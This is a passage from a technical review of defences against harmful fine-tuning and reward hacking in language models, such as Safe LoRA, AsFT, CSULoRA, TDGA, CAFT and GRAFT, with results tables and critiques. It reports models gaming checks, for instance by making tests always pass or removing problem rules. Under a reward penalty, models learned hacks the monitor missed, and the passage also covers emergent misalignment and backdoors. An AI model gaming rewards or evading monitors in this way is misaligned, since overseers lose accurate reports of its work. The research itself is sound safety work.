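| Llama-2-7B | Medical | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 11.3 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Maths | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Medical | 18.2 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medical | 14.2 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

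Safe LoRA always removed some of the harm that fine-tuning had added, between 24% and 83%, but never all of it. The lowest figure was for Llama-2, so the age of the model is not the whole explanation. Task accuracy was at most 1.3 points below ordinary LoRA's, and it was higher in all four Qwen runs.

SafeMERGE uses the same C and cosine, but only to identify suspect matrices. It then mixes the task update in those matrices with the update from a second adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues trained on up to 2,500 safety examples. Some of its advantage over Safe LoRA must come from this extra safety training, which also explains how the three newer models could end up safer than they started.

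Its results do suggest that the cosine is useful for choosing matrices. When Djuhera and colleagues replaced it with the Euclidean distance between ΔW and CΔW, Llama-3.1's maths accuracy fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.8% to 17.4%. Since C shrinks most updates to almost nothing, this distance is probably close to the length of ΔW, so it would pick the matrices that changed most during fine-tuning.

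The right threshold varies from model to model. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 on Llama-2. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95 for Mistral-7B. It had to build V from a different chat model, Zephyr-7B, because Mistral's own instruction-tuned version gave poor results. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) kept the released code's default of 0.5 and trained two models on data that was 5% harmful. Safe LoRA cut attack success from 48.9% to 4.0% on Gemma-3-4B but didn't help on Llama-3.2-3B, where 62.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 60.6% under plain LoRA. A threshold of 0.35 projected so little of the Llama model that the results barely differed from plain LoRA's.

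A better threshold might have made Safe LoRA work in the Llama run, but someone would have to find it by testing the model on harmful requests, which weakens the claim that Safe LoRA needs no data. Engineers also can't settle the matter by comparing scores from different papers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that even the evaluations of Safe LoRA and its close rival SaLoRA differ in the layers trained, training settings, harmful questions and judge.

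*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares pairs of adapters trained on the same domain with and without added safety data. The weight changes that made the adapters safe had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 between domains, and the paper concludes that no fixed direction can repair every adapter. This is strong evidence against a fixed list with one direction, but weaker evidence against a list of thousands, because two changes can be at right angles to each other and still lie in the same large subspace. A separate dispute is whether V's directions have much to do with safety.

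### AsFT: a penalty during training

Yang and colleagues argue that correcting only some matrices after training, as Safe LoRA does, disrupts what the model has learned across layers. This disruption can grow over several rounds of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA after each of three successive tasks, using adapters from a finished run. Each later adapter had therefore been trained on weights that the projection then changed.

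AsFT avoids this by constraining the update during training, with the penalty λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², where C is the exact projector built from V.

Yang and colleagues chose this penalty after measuring how far they could push a model's weights before the model became unsafe. They tested the alignment direction and the direction in which harmful fine-tuning had moved the weights.

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction |
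|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin". The measurements don't justify penalising every unlisted direction, because they show only that one such direction is dangerous. Earlier work described in their paper found that models stay safe under moderate pushes in random directions, and almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to V. AsFT is therefore cautious, and it penalises much harmless movement along with the harmful.

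They also report that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to V than random ones, with average cosines of 0.0006 and 0.0085 respectively. The random figure is oddly high, since a random direction in a matrix of 17 million weights should have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0002 with any fixed direction. Yang and colleagues may have compared shorter vectors, such as single rows, but as reported, the comparison is weak evidence that harmful updates overlap unusually little with V.

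The penalty has the same problem as the exact projector. If V is a square matrix of full rank, I − C is zero and so is the penalty, yet AsFT clearly changed the models. The formula also makes sense if V is a single vector containing all of a matrix's weights. The allowlist then has only one direction, and with cosines this small, nearly the whole update falls outside it. The penalty becomes almost the same as λ‖ΔW‖², which just discourages moving far from the original model in any direction.

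In the main ablation, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead. The share of harmful answers stayed high, and they concluded that the choice of direction is what matters. But on the single-vector reading, less than 0.01% of an update's squared length lies along that direction, so the penalty would do nothing whether or not the direction had any connection to safety.

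AsFT nevertheless did better than Safe LoRA in direct comparisons. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers and the task accuracy after training on news classification with 10% harmful data.

| Model | LoRA: unsafe / accuracy | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 / 90.3 | 26.4 / 87.8 | 15.2 / 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2 / 90.3 | 8.4 / 85.5 | 5.2 / 87.9 |
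| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 / 88.3 | 8.4 / 84.7 | 6.0 / 86.6 |

The gap was wider on school maths, where Llama-2 gave unsafe answers 36.0% of the time with Safe LoRA and 14.4% with AsFT. Safe LoRA was also less steady on the news task, where its rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 20.0% when the harmful share of the data rose from 15% to 20%. AsFT stayed below 7% throughout.

The accuracy figures may overstate how well AsFT performs. In tests by Peng and colleagues, its accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty's strength, λ, could explain some of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that any λ from 0.1 to 10 worked and that accuracy dropped above 10, but that range may not suit other tasks.

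They also built a version for developers who don't have the base model. It estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them, which makes it a blocklist. Across five dataset sizes, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers 14.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0% with the blocklist and 3.2% with the allowlist. Accuracy was about 84% in all three cases. This rare comparison of the two rules within one study favours the allowlist, but it doesn't equalise how much movement each rule permits.

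### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of deleting

CSULoRA (Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, May 2026) returns to correcting a finished adapter. It first keeps only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its squared length, on both the output and input sides. This gives two true projectors, P for outputs and Q for inputs, and avoids the identity problem because V's weak directions are excluded.

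The projectors split an update into four blocks:

- PΔWQ, which lies inside the list on both sides
- PΔW(I − Q), inside on the output side only
- (I − P)ΔWQ, inside on the input side only
- (I − P)ΔW(I − Q), outside on both sides

CSULoRA keeps the fully listed block unchanged and multiplies each of the other three by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is that block's squared length divided by a reference value. The reference value is the squared length of the fully listed block plus 5% of the squared length of the whole update. This scaling solves a small optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on the squared length of each of the other three blocks. Because the four blocks are at right angles to one another, each can be solved separately, and no further training is needed. The result can have up to twice the adapter's rank, so a final step keeps only its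 largest components.

Suppose the four blocks have squared lengths of 1, 2, 2 and 5. The reference value is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two half-listed blocks have λ = 1.33 and shrink to 43% of their length, and the unlisted block has λ = 3.33 and shrinks to 23%. The corrected update has a squared length of about 2, compared with 10 before correction and 1 under a strict allowlist.

The table shows the results on the data that was 5% harmful. The other 95% taught the models to follow detailed formatting instructions, and the utility score measures how well they do this. RESTA, another correction for finished models, adds a fixed safety vector to the weights.

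| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks / utility | Gemma-3-4B: attacks / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 / 73.6 | 2.5 / 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 / 80.9 | 4.0 / 85.1 |
| RESTA | 5.2 / 66.5 | 6.5 / 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

On Gemma, the model fine-tuned with CSULoRA was safer than the original and kept all of the utility gained from LoRA. On Llama, it kept 60% of the gain. CSULoRA also treats similar matrices similarly because it needs no threshold. Safe LoRA's threshold was the source of its problems on Llama. It forces an all-or-nothing decision for each matrix, so a matrix that scores 0.51 keeps its whole update while one that scores 0.49 may lose nearly all of it.

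It gives up the ability to forbid anything. Even an update that lies entirely outside the list keeps 1/21 of its length, because λ cannot exceed 20. The shrinkage also depends on a block's size, not its content. If an unlisted block holds 1% of an update's squared length and the fully listed block holds half, the unlisted block keeps 98% of its length. A small harmful change would therefore survive almost intact, and a large, useful skill outside the list would shrink the most.

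The evidence is also limited so far. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested two small models with one random seed and detected refusals by pattern matching. They included no norm-matched control, so the four blocks may matter less than the overall reduction in the update's length. They describe the allowlist as a proxy that may mix safety with everything else the chat model learned after its base version.

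## Failures nobody listed in advance

A model may be able to produce an unforeseen failure using only the directions on an allowlist, and a blocklist may remove an unforeseen failure that closely resembles one of its entries. An allowlist is therefore not necessarily safer against every unforeseen failure, even though it forbids all unlisted directions. Finding out whether either case occurs takes an experiment in which a model could learn a bad behaviour that nobody specified when setting up the defence.

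### An allowlist from a short clean run

Deng and colleagues ran such an experiment on reward hacking. They first compared the strongest output direction of a model's total update at steps 20 and 80. In a clean reinforcement-learning run, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run where the model learned to exploit a loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in a few layers the similarity fell below 0.1. They concluded that reward hacking begins when training turns away from the direction that honest learning follows. The comparison is limited evidence for this, because any run that switches to a new behaviour partway through might turn in the same way.

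Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), builds an allowlist from honest training:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
2. Decompose the resulting update to each weight matrix, and keep the K strongest output directions u₁ to u_K with their singular values σ₁ to σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, split each gradient into its parts along these directions, multiply the i-th part by σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K), and discard everything else.

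None of these steps describes the loophole, so the experiment tests an unlisted failure. The table shows the true reward of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the maths problems described earlier, starting with the ordinary run that collapsed.

| Method | After one pass | After two passes | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
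| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

The two rival methods do not restrict the update's direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising large gradients, on the expectation that reward hacks are sharp peaks, where a small change in the model greatly changes its score. The other method, sharpness-aware minimisation, also favours flatter solutions. Both delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover flat regions where the reward is wrong, and a loophole that works on every problem could be one of those.

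The rank-1 run went longest without hacking, and its training reward had still not reached the hacking level of about 0.9 after 400 steps. The rank-5 and rank-10 runs began hacking at about step 200. The reported batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass, so the two-pass figures describe the model at around step 190 and give little evidence of how the larger lists perform once hacking starts.

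The singular-value weights make it harder to compare ranks. Because they add up to one, they leave a rank-1 projection unchanged but shrink higher-rank ones. Raising the rank therefore adds directions but slows movement along the strongest one. An optimiser such as Adam would offset some of that shrinkage, but Deng and colleagues do not say which optimiser they used.

Deng and colleagues call their work a preliminary study, which seems right because several comparisons are missing. In a matrix with 2,048 rows, a rank-1 allowlist would make a random gradient about 45 times shorter, which might delay hacking by itself. They did not test a norm-matched control, a random subspace of the same rank, or a blocklist. They also gave the clean examples only to TDGA, though mixing the same examples into ordinary training might have helped. They tabulate the peak true reward but not its starting value,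 so the numbers do not show how much the constrained models learned. A model that barely changed would also hold its true reward steady.

Testing unrelated and random directions as controls can overturn a result. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a small experiment that tried to recognise cheating solutions to programming problems by comparing them with one direction, computed from pairs of honest and cheating solutions. Updates from the recognised cheats went to a removable part of the model. After that part was removed, the model cheated 0% of the time, compared with 32% without the method. But a direction computed by contrasting vampires with werewolves also brought the rate to zero, and a random direction brought it to 9%. The experimenter had inserted ready-made cheating solutions into the training, and almost any direction could distinguish inserted text from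 the model's own.

### A blocklist of concepts

Training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes may recommend self-harm to someone who asks an everyday question. A developer who wants the model to learn only the coding behaviour can't list every other kind of misbehaviour in advance.

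Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) instead blocks the concepts behind the misbehaviour. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model without any constraint, and find directions in its internal vectors that stand for unwanted concepts. One way is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the fine-tuned model's vectors differ most from the original's. Another is a sparse autoencoder.
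2. Fine-tune the original model again. This time, remove the part of each internal vector h along the listed directions, replacing h with h − UUᵀh.
3. Stop removing anything once training ends, and use the model normally.

By removing listed directions from internal vectors, CAFT also blocks some weight changes. Suppose a matrix W produces h = Wx just before the removal. The error signal δ passes back through the same projection, so the gradient for W becomes (I − UUᵀ)δxᵀ, which is an output-side blocklist. A matrix that reads the reduced vector directly gets no input along the listed directions, so its gradient has no component along them either. Unlike a blocklist on weight updates, CAFT also changes what the model computes during training.

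kh4dien and colleagues tested CAFT on two models that they trained to write insecure code. With directions from principal component analysis, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Simply training on fewer examples left the Qwen model much more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability, so CAFT was not just limiting how much the model learned. Directions that researchers had chosen by inspecting them also worked better than random ones or the ones that ranked highest. The evidence that the choice of directions matters is therefore much better here than for TDGA.

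Researchers also tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue matched the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but gender stereotypes about professions always gave the same answer as the grammar. On tests that reversed such cues, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning often scored near 0%, and CAFT raised accuracy to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on a task that required answering one grammatical question while ignoring another, because the researchers could not find separate directions for the two.

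CAFT works from the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, without examples of the failure. But a person still has to recognise which concepts are unwanted. For the insecure-code models, some of the listed directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets, which are easy to recognise as unwanted. An innocent-looking concept that led to a failure would be much harder to identify.

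kh4dien and colleagues expect that training on examples of good behaviour would work better where such examples exist. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, provide some support for this. They did not test CAFT, but of the defences they did test, the best overall was to mix in general instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned one. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions also prevented misalignment, but it hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour.

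Casademunt tested CAFT's change to the internal vectors and its change to the gradients separately to find out which produces its effect. Changing only the vectors worked nearly as well as full CAFT on one of the two models but had no effect on the other. Changing only the gradients did not work on the first model but recovered most of the benefit on the second. The gradient-only version is the closest to a blocklist on weight updates, so such a blocklist may work on one model and fail on another, even with directions found in the same way. Casademunt suggests that the first model may have learned to use other misaligned directions, or to respond more strongly to the listed ones in later layers, but she regards the question as open.

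*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training can circumvent a blocklist. Ustaomeroglu and Qu listed 20 sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the original model misaligned, and moving them the other way could partly repair a misaligned model. They then added a penalty during fine-tuning for moving the features in the bad direction. Although they had found the features in a model trained to give bad financial advice, the same list worked in six subjects, including health, law and insecure code. On average, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% and the intended behaviour by only 4%. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, gave partial protection at best.

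The protection weakened when training continued. In one run with a fixed penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data, compared with about 40% after one pass of unconstrained training. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the listed features had not moved. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the monitored one. Repeating their search on the misaligned model, they found new features in the monitored layer, with about 60% as much influence over misalignment as the original ones. Adding these to the list lowered misalignment again. The early results would not have revealed that the first list was too short.

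### Labelling some hacks and not others

CAFT and BLOCK-EM try to cover a whole family of failures by listing what they have in common. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested a related idea in October 2026: whether recognising some reward hacks is enough to suppress others. Their method, GRAFT, is not a projection. It freezes the original weights and adds two groups of new neurons to every MLP module, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. A monitor that can detect only certain hacks then decides which adapter learns from each of the model's attempts:

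- If the monitor flags the attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength.
- If the monitor does not flag it, both adapters learn from it.

In between, the retain adapter also trains on its own, usually on a task with no opportunity to cheat. After training, the engineer deletes the forget adapter. The monitor never changes the reward for attempts that use both adapters, so on those attempts the model gains nothing by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

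The main test used Qwen3-8B and a number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return both its solution and the program that checked it. It could cheat by making the check always pass, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

| Training method | Attempts that cheated |
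|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 4.7% |
| Lower reward for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

GRAFT also raised the share of problems solved honestly by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. Under the reward penalty, the model stopped using the cheat that the monitor could detect and learned to remove the rule about using each number once, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

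If a blocklist stops a model from learning one hack but another is still rewarded, the model may learn the other instead. Ward and colleagues did not test a blocklist, but their reward penalty shows how blocking a known failure can lead to an unlisted one.

The low figure for GRAFT is weak evidence that labels on one hack remove another. The model was already earning full reward by making the check always pass, so training put little pressure on the model to explore the unlabelled hacks. They never became more common, and the deletion had almost nothing to remove.

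Six toy environments, tested with a model of 135 million weights, are a better test because in some of them the model used both detectable and undetectable hacks throughout training. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", the last of which the monitor missed. Penalising or filtering flagged answers taught the models to use undetectable hacks almost exclusively. With GRAFT, deleting the forget adapter suppressed both kinds of hack.

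The result depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. In a similar environment based on addition, the monitor detected "indeed" and missed the other three words. When Ward and colleagues reversed this, so that the monitor detected those three and missed "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Swapping the detected and missed hacks in two other environments mostly did no harm, which they attribute to the monitor still detecting a substantial share of the hacks there. Labelling one hack therefore does not reliably suppress another, even when the two are near-synonyms.

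An experiment by Ward and colleagues gives some evidence of wider coverage. They took the Qwen3-8B model from the number game and gave it programming problems in the same format. With the forget adapter still in place, it cheated on 40% of them, compared with 12% for the starting model. It usually cheated by writing the expected answer straight into its program, which was impossible in the number game. Deleting the adapter brought the rate down to 10%, so the adapter had learned, in part, a general tendency to cheat. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter barely affected how often the model cheated.

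In their largest experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacks, and labelled a random fifth of the hacks. The fine-tuned model never cheated on 99 new tasks when a prompt told it to, whereas the model without this fine-tuning cheated about 30% of the time. This result comes from a single run, and the unlabelled hacks were of the same kinds as the labelled ones. It shows that GRAFT can work when labels are missing, which is easier than handling a kind of hack that nobody has labelled.

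GRAFT may work because features that the forget adapter learns from labelled hacks also help it produce unlabelled ones, leaving less for the retain adapter to learn. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to get the same effect without labels by starting one adapter in a direction associated with cheating. In a corrected setup without inserted solutions, deleting that adapter reduced hacking from 53% to 20%. Each test used only 32 prompts, so these figures are rough.

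### What each kind of list covers

A blocklist blocks an unforeseen failure to the extent that the failure resembles something on the list. For a single listed direction, the resemblance is measured by the cosine between that direction and the failure's direction. If the cosine is c, the blocklist leaves √(1 − c²) of the failure's length. Even at a cosine of 0.9, 44% of the length remains, and at 0.5, 87% remains. If the remaining part still raises the reward, further training can build it up again.

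How widely a direction applies therefore has to be tested, and the evidence conflicts. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) computed a "shortcut" direction in a model's internal vectors from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The direction still separated coding attempts that rewrote their own tests from those that did not, scoring 97.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports much weaker results on a similar loophole. No direction built from example pairs, whether from internal vectors or weight gradients, scored above 0.5 out of 1 as a detector. Both results could be right, because the two scores measure different things and the second experiment tested a model that had only just begun to cheat. Neither result shows that blocking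 the direction in weight updates would stop the hack.

An allowlist can block a new failure that resembles no earlier one, but only if the model cannot build the harmful behaviour out of trusted directions. The TDGA allowlist leaves more room for such behaviour than its rank suggests, because it restricts which output patterns an update can add but not the inputs that trigger them. Suppose u is a trusted output pattern that makes the model state its answer confidently, and clean training adds u when the input matches v, a sign of a finished calculation. An update uwᵀ would add the same pattern when the input matches w, the sign of a loophole. The allowlist would keep all of this update, because uuᵀ(uwᵀ) = uwᵀ. In a matrix with 2,048 columns, a rank-1 allowlist of this kind still leaves 2,048 independent directions in which the weights can move. Restricting the input side as well would close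 this gap, but it would also prevent the model from learning to use a familiar output in a new situation.

Backdoors provide some evidence on whether harm requires untrusted directions. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the five strongest input directions of a backdoored update with those of a clean one, using models that describe images. Most of the backdoored directions lay within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing it reduced the attack's success to nearly zero for all six kinds of attack they tried. As few as two steps of clean training were enough to identify that direction, which makes the short clean run in TDGA more plausible.

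However, the attack succeeded only occasionally when the odd direction was kept and the rest were discarded, so the backdoor also depended on the trusted directions. An allowlist of clean directions would have stopped these backdoors by removing the odd direction, which they needed. But the models had learned them without constraints, and a model trained under an allowlist might have learned a backdoor that used only trusted directions.

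A developer could test for this by training a model on deliberately harmful data with the allowlist in force and measuring how much harm it learns. The loophole experiment by Deng and colleagues does this for one kind of hack. A failure would show that the allowlist is too loose, but a pass would be weaker evidence because someone still has to choose which harms to try.

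## Whether harmful and useful changes can be separated, and the cost to capability

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA keep weight updates mainly along the directions that safety training used. SafeGrad, SPF and GuardSpace block updates that would disturb refusal. These two constraints seem to contradict each other, because safety training must have changed something that affects refusal.

### How both instructions can be right

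The alignment matrix ranks directions by how far safety training moved the weights along them, whereas a sensitivity list ranks them by how much the finished model's behaviour on harmful requests would change if the weights moved along them. SafeGrad estimates this sensitivity from a gradient, while *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses the inputs each layer receives on harmful prompts. Springer and colleagues likewise define "alignment-sensitive" directions as those along which an update degrades safety.

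Ranking directions by how far safety training moved them can give the opposite order from ranking them by how sensitive the safety loss is to them. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its safety loss is ½(100a² + b²). Safety training starts at a = −0.1 and b = −2 and ends at the minimum, a = b = 0. It moved b 20 times as far as a, so b ranks first on the alignment list. But moving a by 0.5 from the minimum would raise the loss by 12.5, while moving b by 0.5 would raise it by only 0.125, so a ranks first on the sensitivity list. Allowing only b is then the same rule as blocking only a, since both let b change and hold a fixed. The tolerances Yang and colleagues measured for AsFT are consistent with this, since Llama-2-7B stayed safe 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one.

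If safety training had instead moved mostly along *a*, both lists would contain the same direction and would actually conflict. An allowlist would let *a* return to its unsafe starting value, while a blocklist would forbid it. A rule that takes sign into account can sometimes resolve the conflict. SafeGrad, for example, blocks only steps that raise the safety loss.

An allowlist and a blocklist can also apply to different sides of a weight matrix. Safe LoRA restricts the patterns an update can add to the output, and GuardSpace restricts the inputs it can respond to. If C projects onto trusted output directions and P onto the null space of sampled harmful prompts, the update CΔWP satisfies both restrictions. It adds only patterns that safety training used, and only for inputs outside the span of those prompts.

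Some methods instead stop safety training from damaging other skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along a few gradients from general-ability data. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) confines safety training to the null space of general-task inputs, so the outputs on those inputs stay the same. An input-side allowlist built from such a safety update would permit changes only on inputs that ordinary tasks barely use. A customer could therefore learn less within the allowlist if the developer had separated safety from capability more completely.

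### Keeping and removing the directions of safety training

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether the alignment matrix isolates safety. They fully fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Each run made one pass over 20,000 maths problems, 4,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, or a maths dataset with 20% harmful data mixed in.

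They then projected the finished update, either keeping only the part along the strongest output directions of the alignment matrix or removing that part. The lists of directions ranged from 1% to 99% of the total. As controls, they used randomly chosen directions of the alignment matrix and directions from a random matrix. A random list keeps about as much of an update's length as an alignment list of the same size, so it served as an approximately norm-matched control.

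The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Each cell gives maths accuracy after maths training, then harmfulness after harmful training. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The last column uses the random matrix.

| Model | Chat model | Whole update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 61% / 2.09 | 53% / 1.80 | 50% / 1.65 |
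| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 72% / 2.16 | 64% / 1.71 | 63% / 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 2.12 | 74% / 1.56 | 75% / 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 36% / 4.07 | 21% / 3.29 | 17% / 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.41 | 24% / 2.34 | 23% / 1.91 |

In all five models, a harmful update did more damage when confined to the strongest alignment directions than when confined to random ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the strongest directions were safe. The strongest quarter of directions preserved 32% to 46% of the harmfulness that training had added, while a random quarter preserved 4% to 20%. Maths accuracy was also higher with the strongest quarter in four of the models, though sometimes by only a point.

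Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour whatever the training data, and do not specifically encode safety. Allowing only 1% of directions did preserve safety, but only because it discarded nearly all of the fine-tuning update. Llama-2-7B then scored 21% on maths and 1.81 for harmfulness, hardly different from the original chat model.

Removing the alignment directions didn't separate harmful changes from useful ones either. On the mixed dataset, usefulness and harmfulness both fell as Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the update. Blocklisting the strongest alignment directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

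The paper shows the removal results only as curves. Its text also cites a table for them, but the table's caption and numbers are for updates kept inside the subspace. The table's scores at 1% are close to the chat model's, whereas removing 1% of directions would have left them close to the fine-tuned model's. One row, the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, also matches the maths-only experiment in the appendix instead of the mixed one. That error is at most three percentage points and doesn't affect the conclusion.

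One objection is that a chat model learns much more than refusal, so its alignment matrix is not a pure safety list. To address this, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the experiments with base models that they had fine-tuned only on answers marked as safe, and found the same pattern. But these models were not very safe. This training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, and later harmful training raised it only to 3.84, which leaves a narrow range for detecting a difference between lists.

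Other checks support the main result. Training Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on safe answers alone, produced the same pattern. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B did not separate safety from maths at any layer. In two Qwen models, scores on a general knowledge test stayed nearly constant and refusals of harmless requests stayed between about 3% and 6%, so the lower harmfulness scores did not come from models breaking down or refusing everything.

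### What subspace overlap can and cannot reveal

The strongest alignment directions might simply be the wrong list, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates with one another. For each update, they kept the fewest output directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ hold k₁ and k₂ such directions, their measure, mode subspace overlap, is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

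The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces, the expected overlap is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, the plane of the first two axes and the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1) have an overlap of ½, which is below the average of ⅔ for a random line.

The measure ignores sign, so a harmful update that exactly reversed safety training would score 1. If safety had its own subspace, harmful and alignment updates should overlap more than any other pair. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but harmful and alignment updates never overlapped most in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the useful and harmful updates typically overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates did.

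Shared starting weights and training settings could explain part of the chat-model result. The useful and harmful runs had both in common, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training of the base model. This explains the second result less well, because the useful and harmful runs there also shared a starting point, yet the useful update was closer to safety training.

A more important limitation is that the overlap measure covers only output directions. As with the TDGA allowlist, two updates might add the same output pattern, one in response to maths questions and the other in response to requests for help with a robbery. Their overlap would be 1, and only a list on the input side could separate them. The high overlap is therefore strong evidence against lists like Safe LoRA's and weaker evidence against lists like GuardSpace's.

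Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the internal vectors produced by 5,000 maths prompts with those produced by 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. They sometimes found more overlap between maths and harmful prompts than between the two harmful sets, and take this as evidence that safety is not linearly separable in these vectors either. But two groups of vectors can span the same subspace and still be linearly separable. For example, if harmful prompts produce vectors (1, x) and harmless ones produce (−1, x), with x varying, both groups span the plane, yet the first number separates them perfectly. The overlap is therefore compatible with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

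Even a subspace that matters for one bad behaviour may be useless as a blocklist for weight updates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes fine-tuning that normally makes a model misaligned well beyond its training task. Removing one subspace from the model's internal vectors throughout training prevented this. Misalignment was 0.0% even when the part of the subspace shared with the model's general assistant behaviour was left in, compared with 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient instead had no effect.

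One possible explanation is that the model already contains weights that can produce the bad behaviour. Suppose a later layer adds the unwanted pattern u whenever it receives v. A gradient blocklist stops training from writing new connections to u, but an earlier layer can still learn to produce v. Removing u from the internal vectors works because it doesn't depend on which weights produce u. Casademunt similarly found that projecting only the gradients failed for one of the two CAFT models.

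### A low-rank safety signal can still overlap with the task

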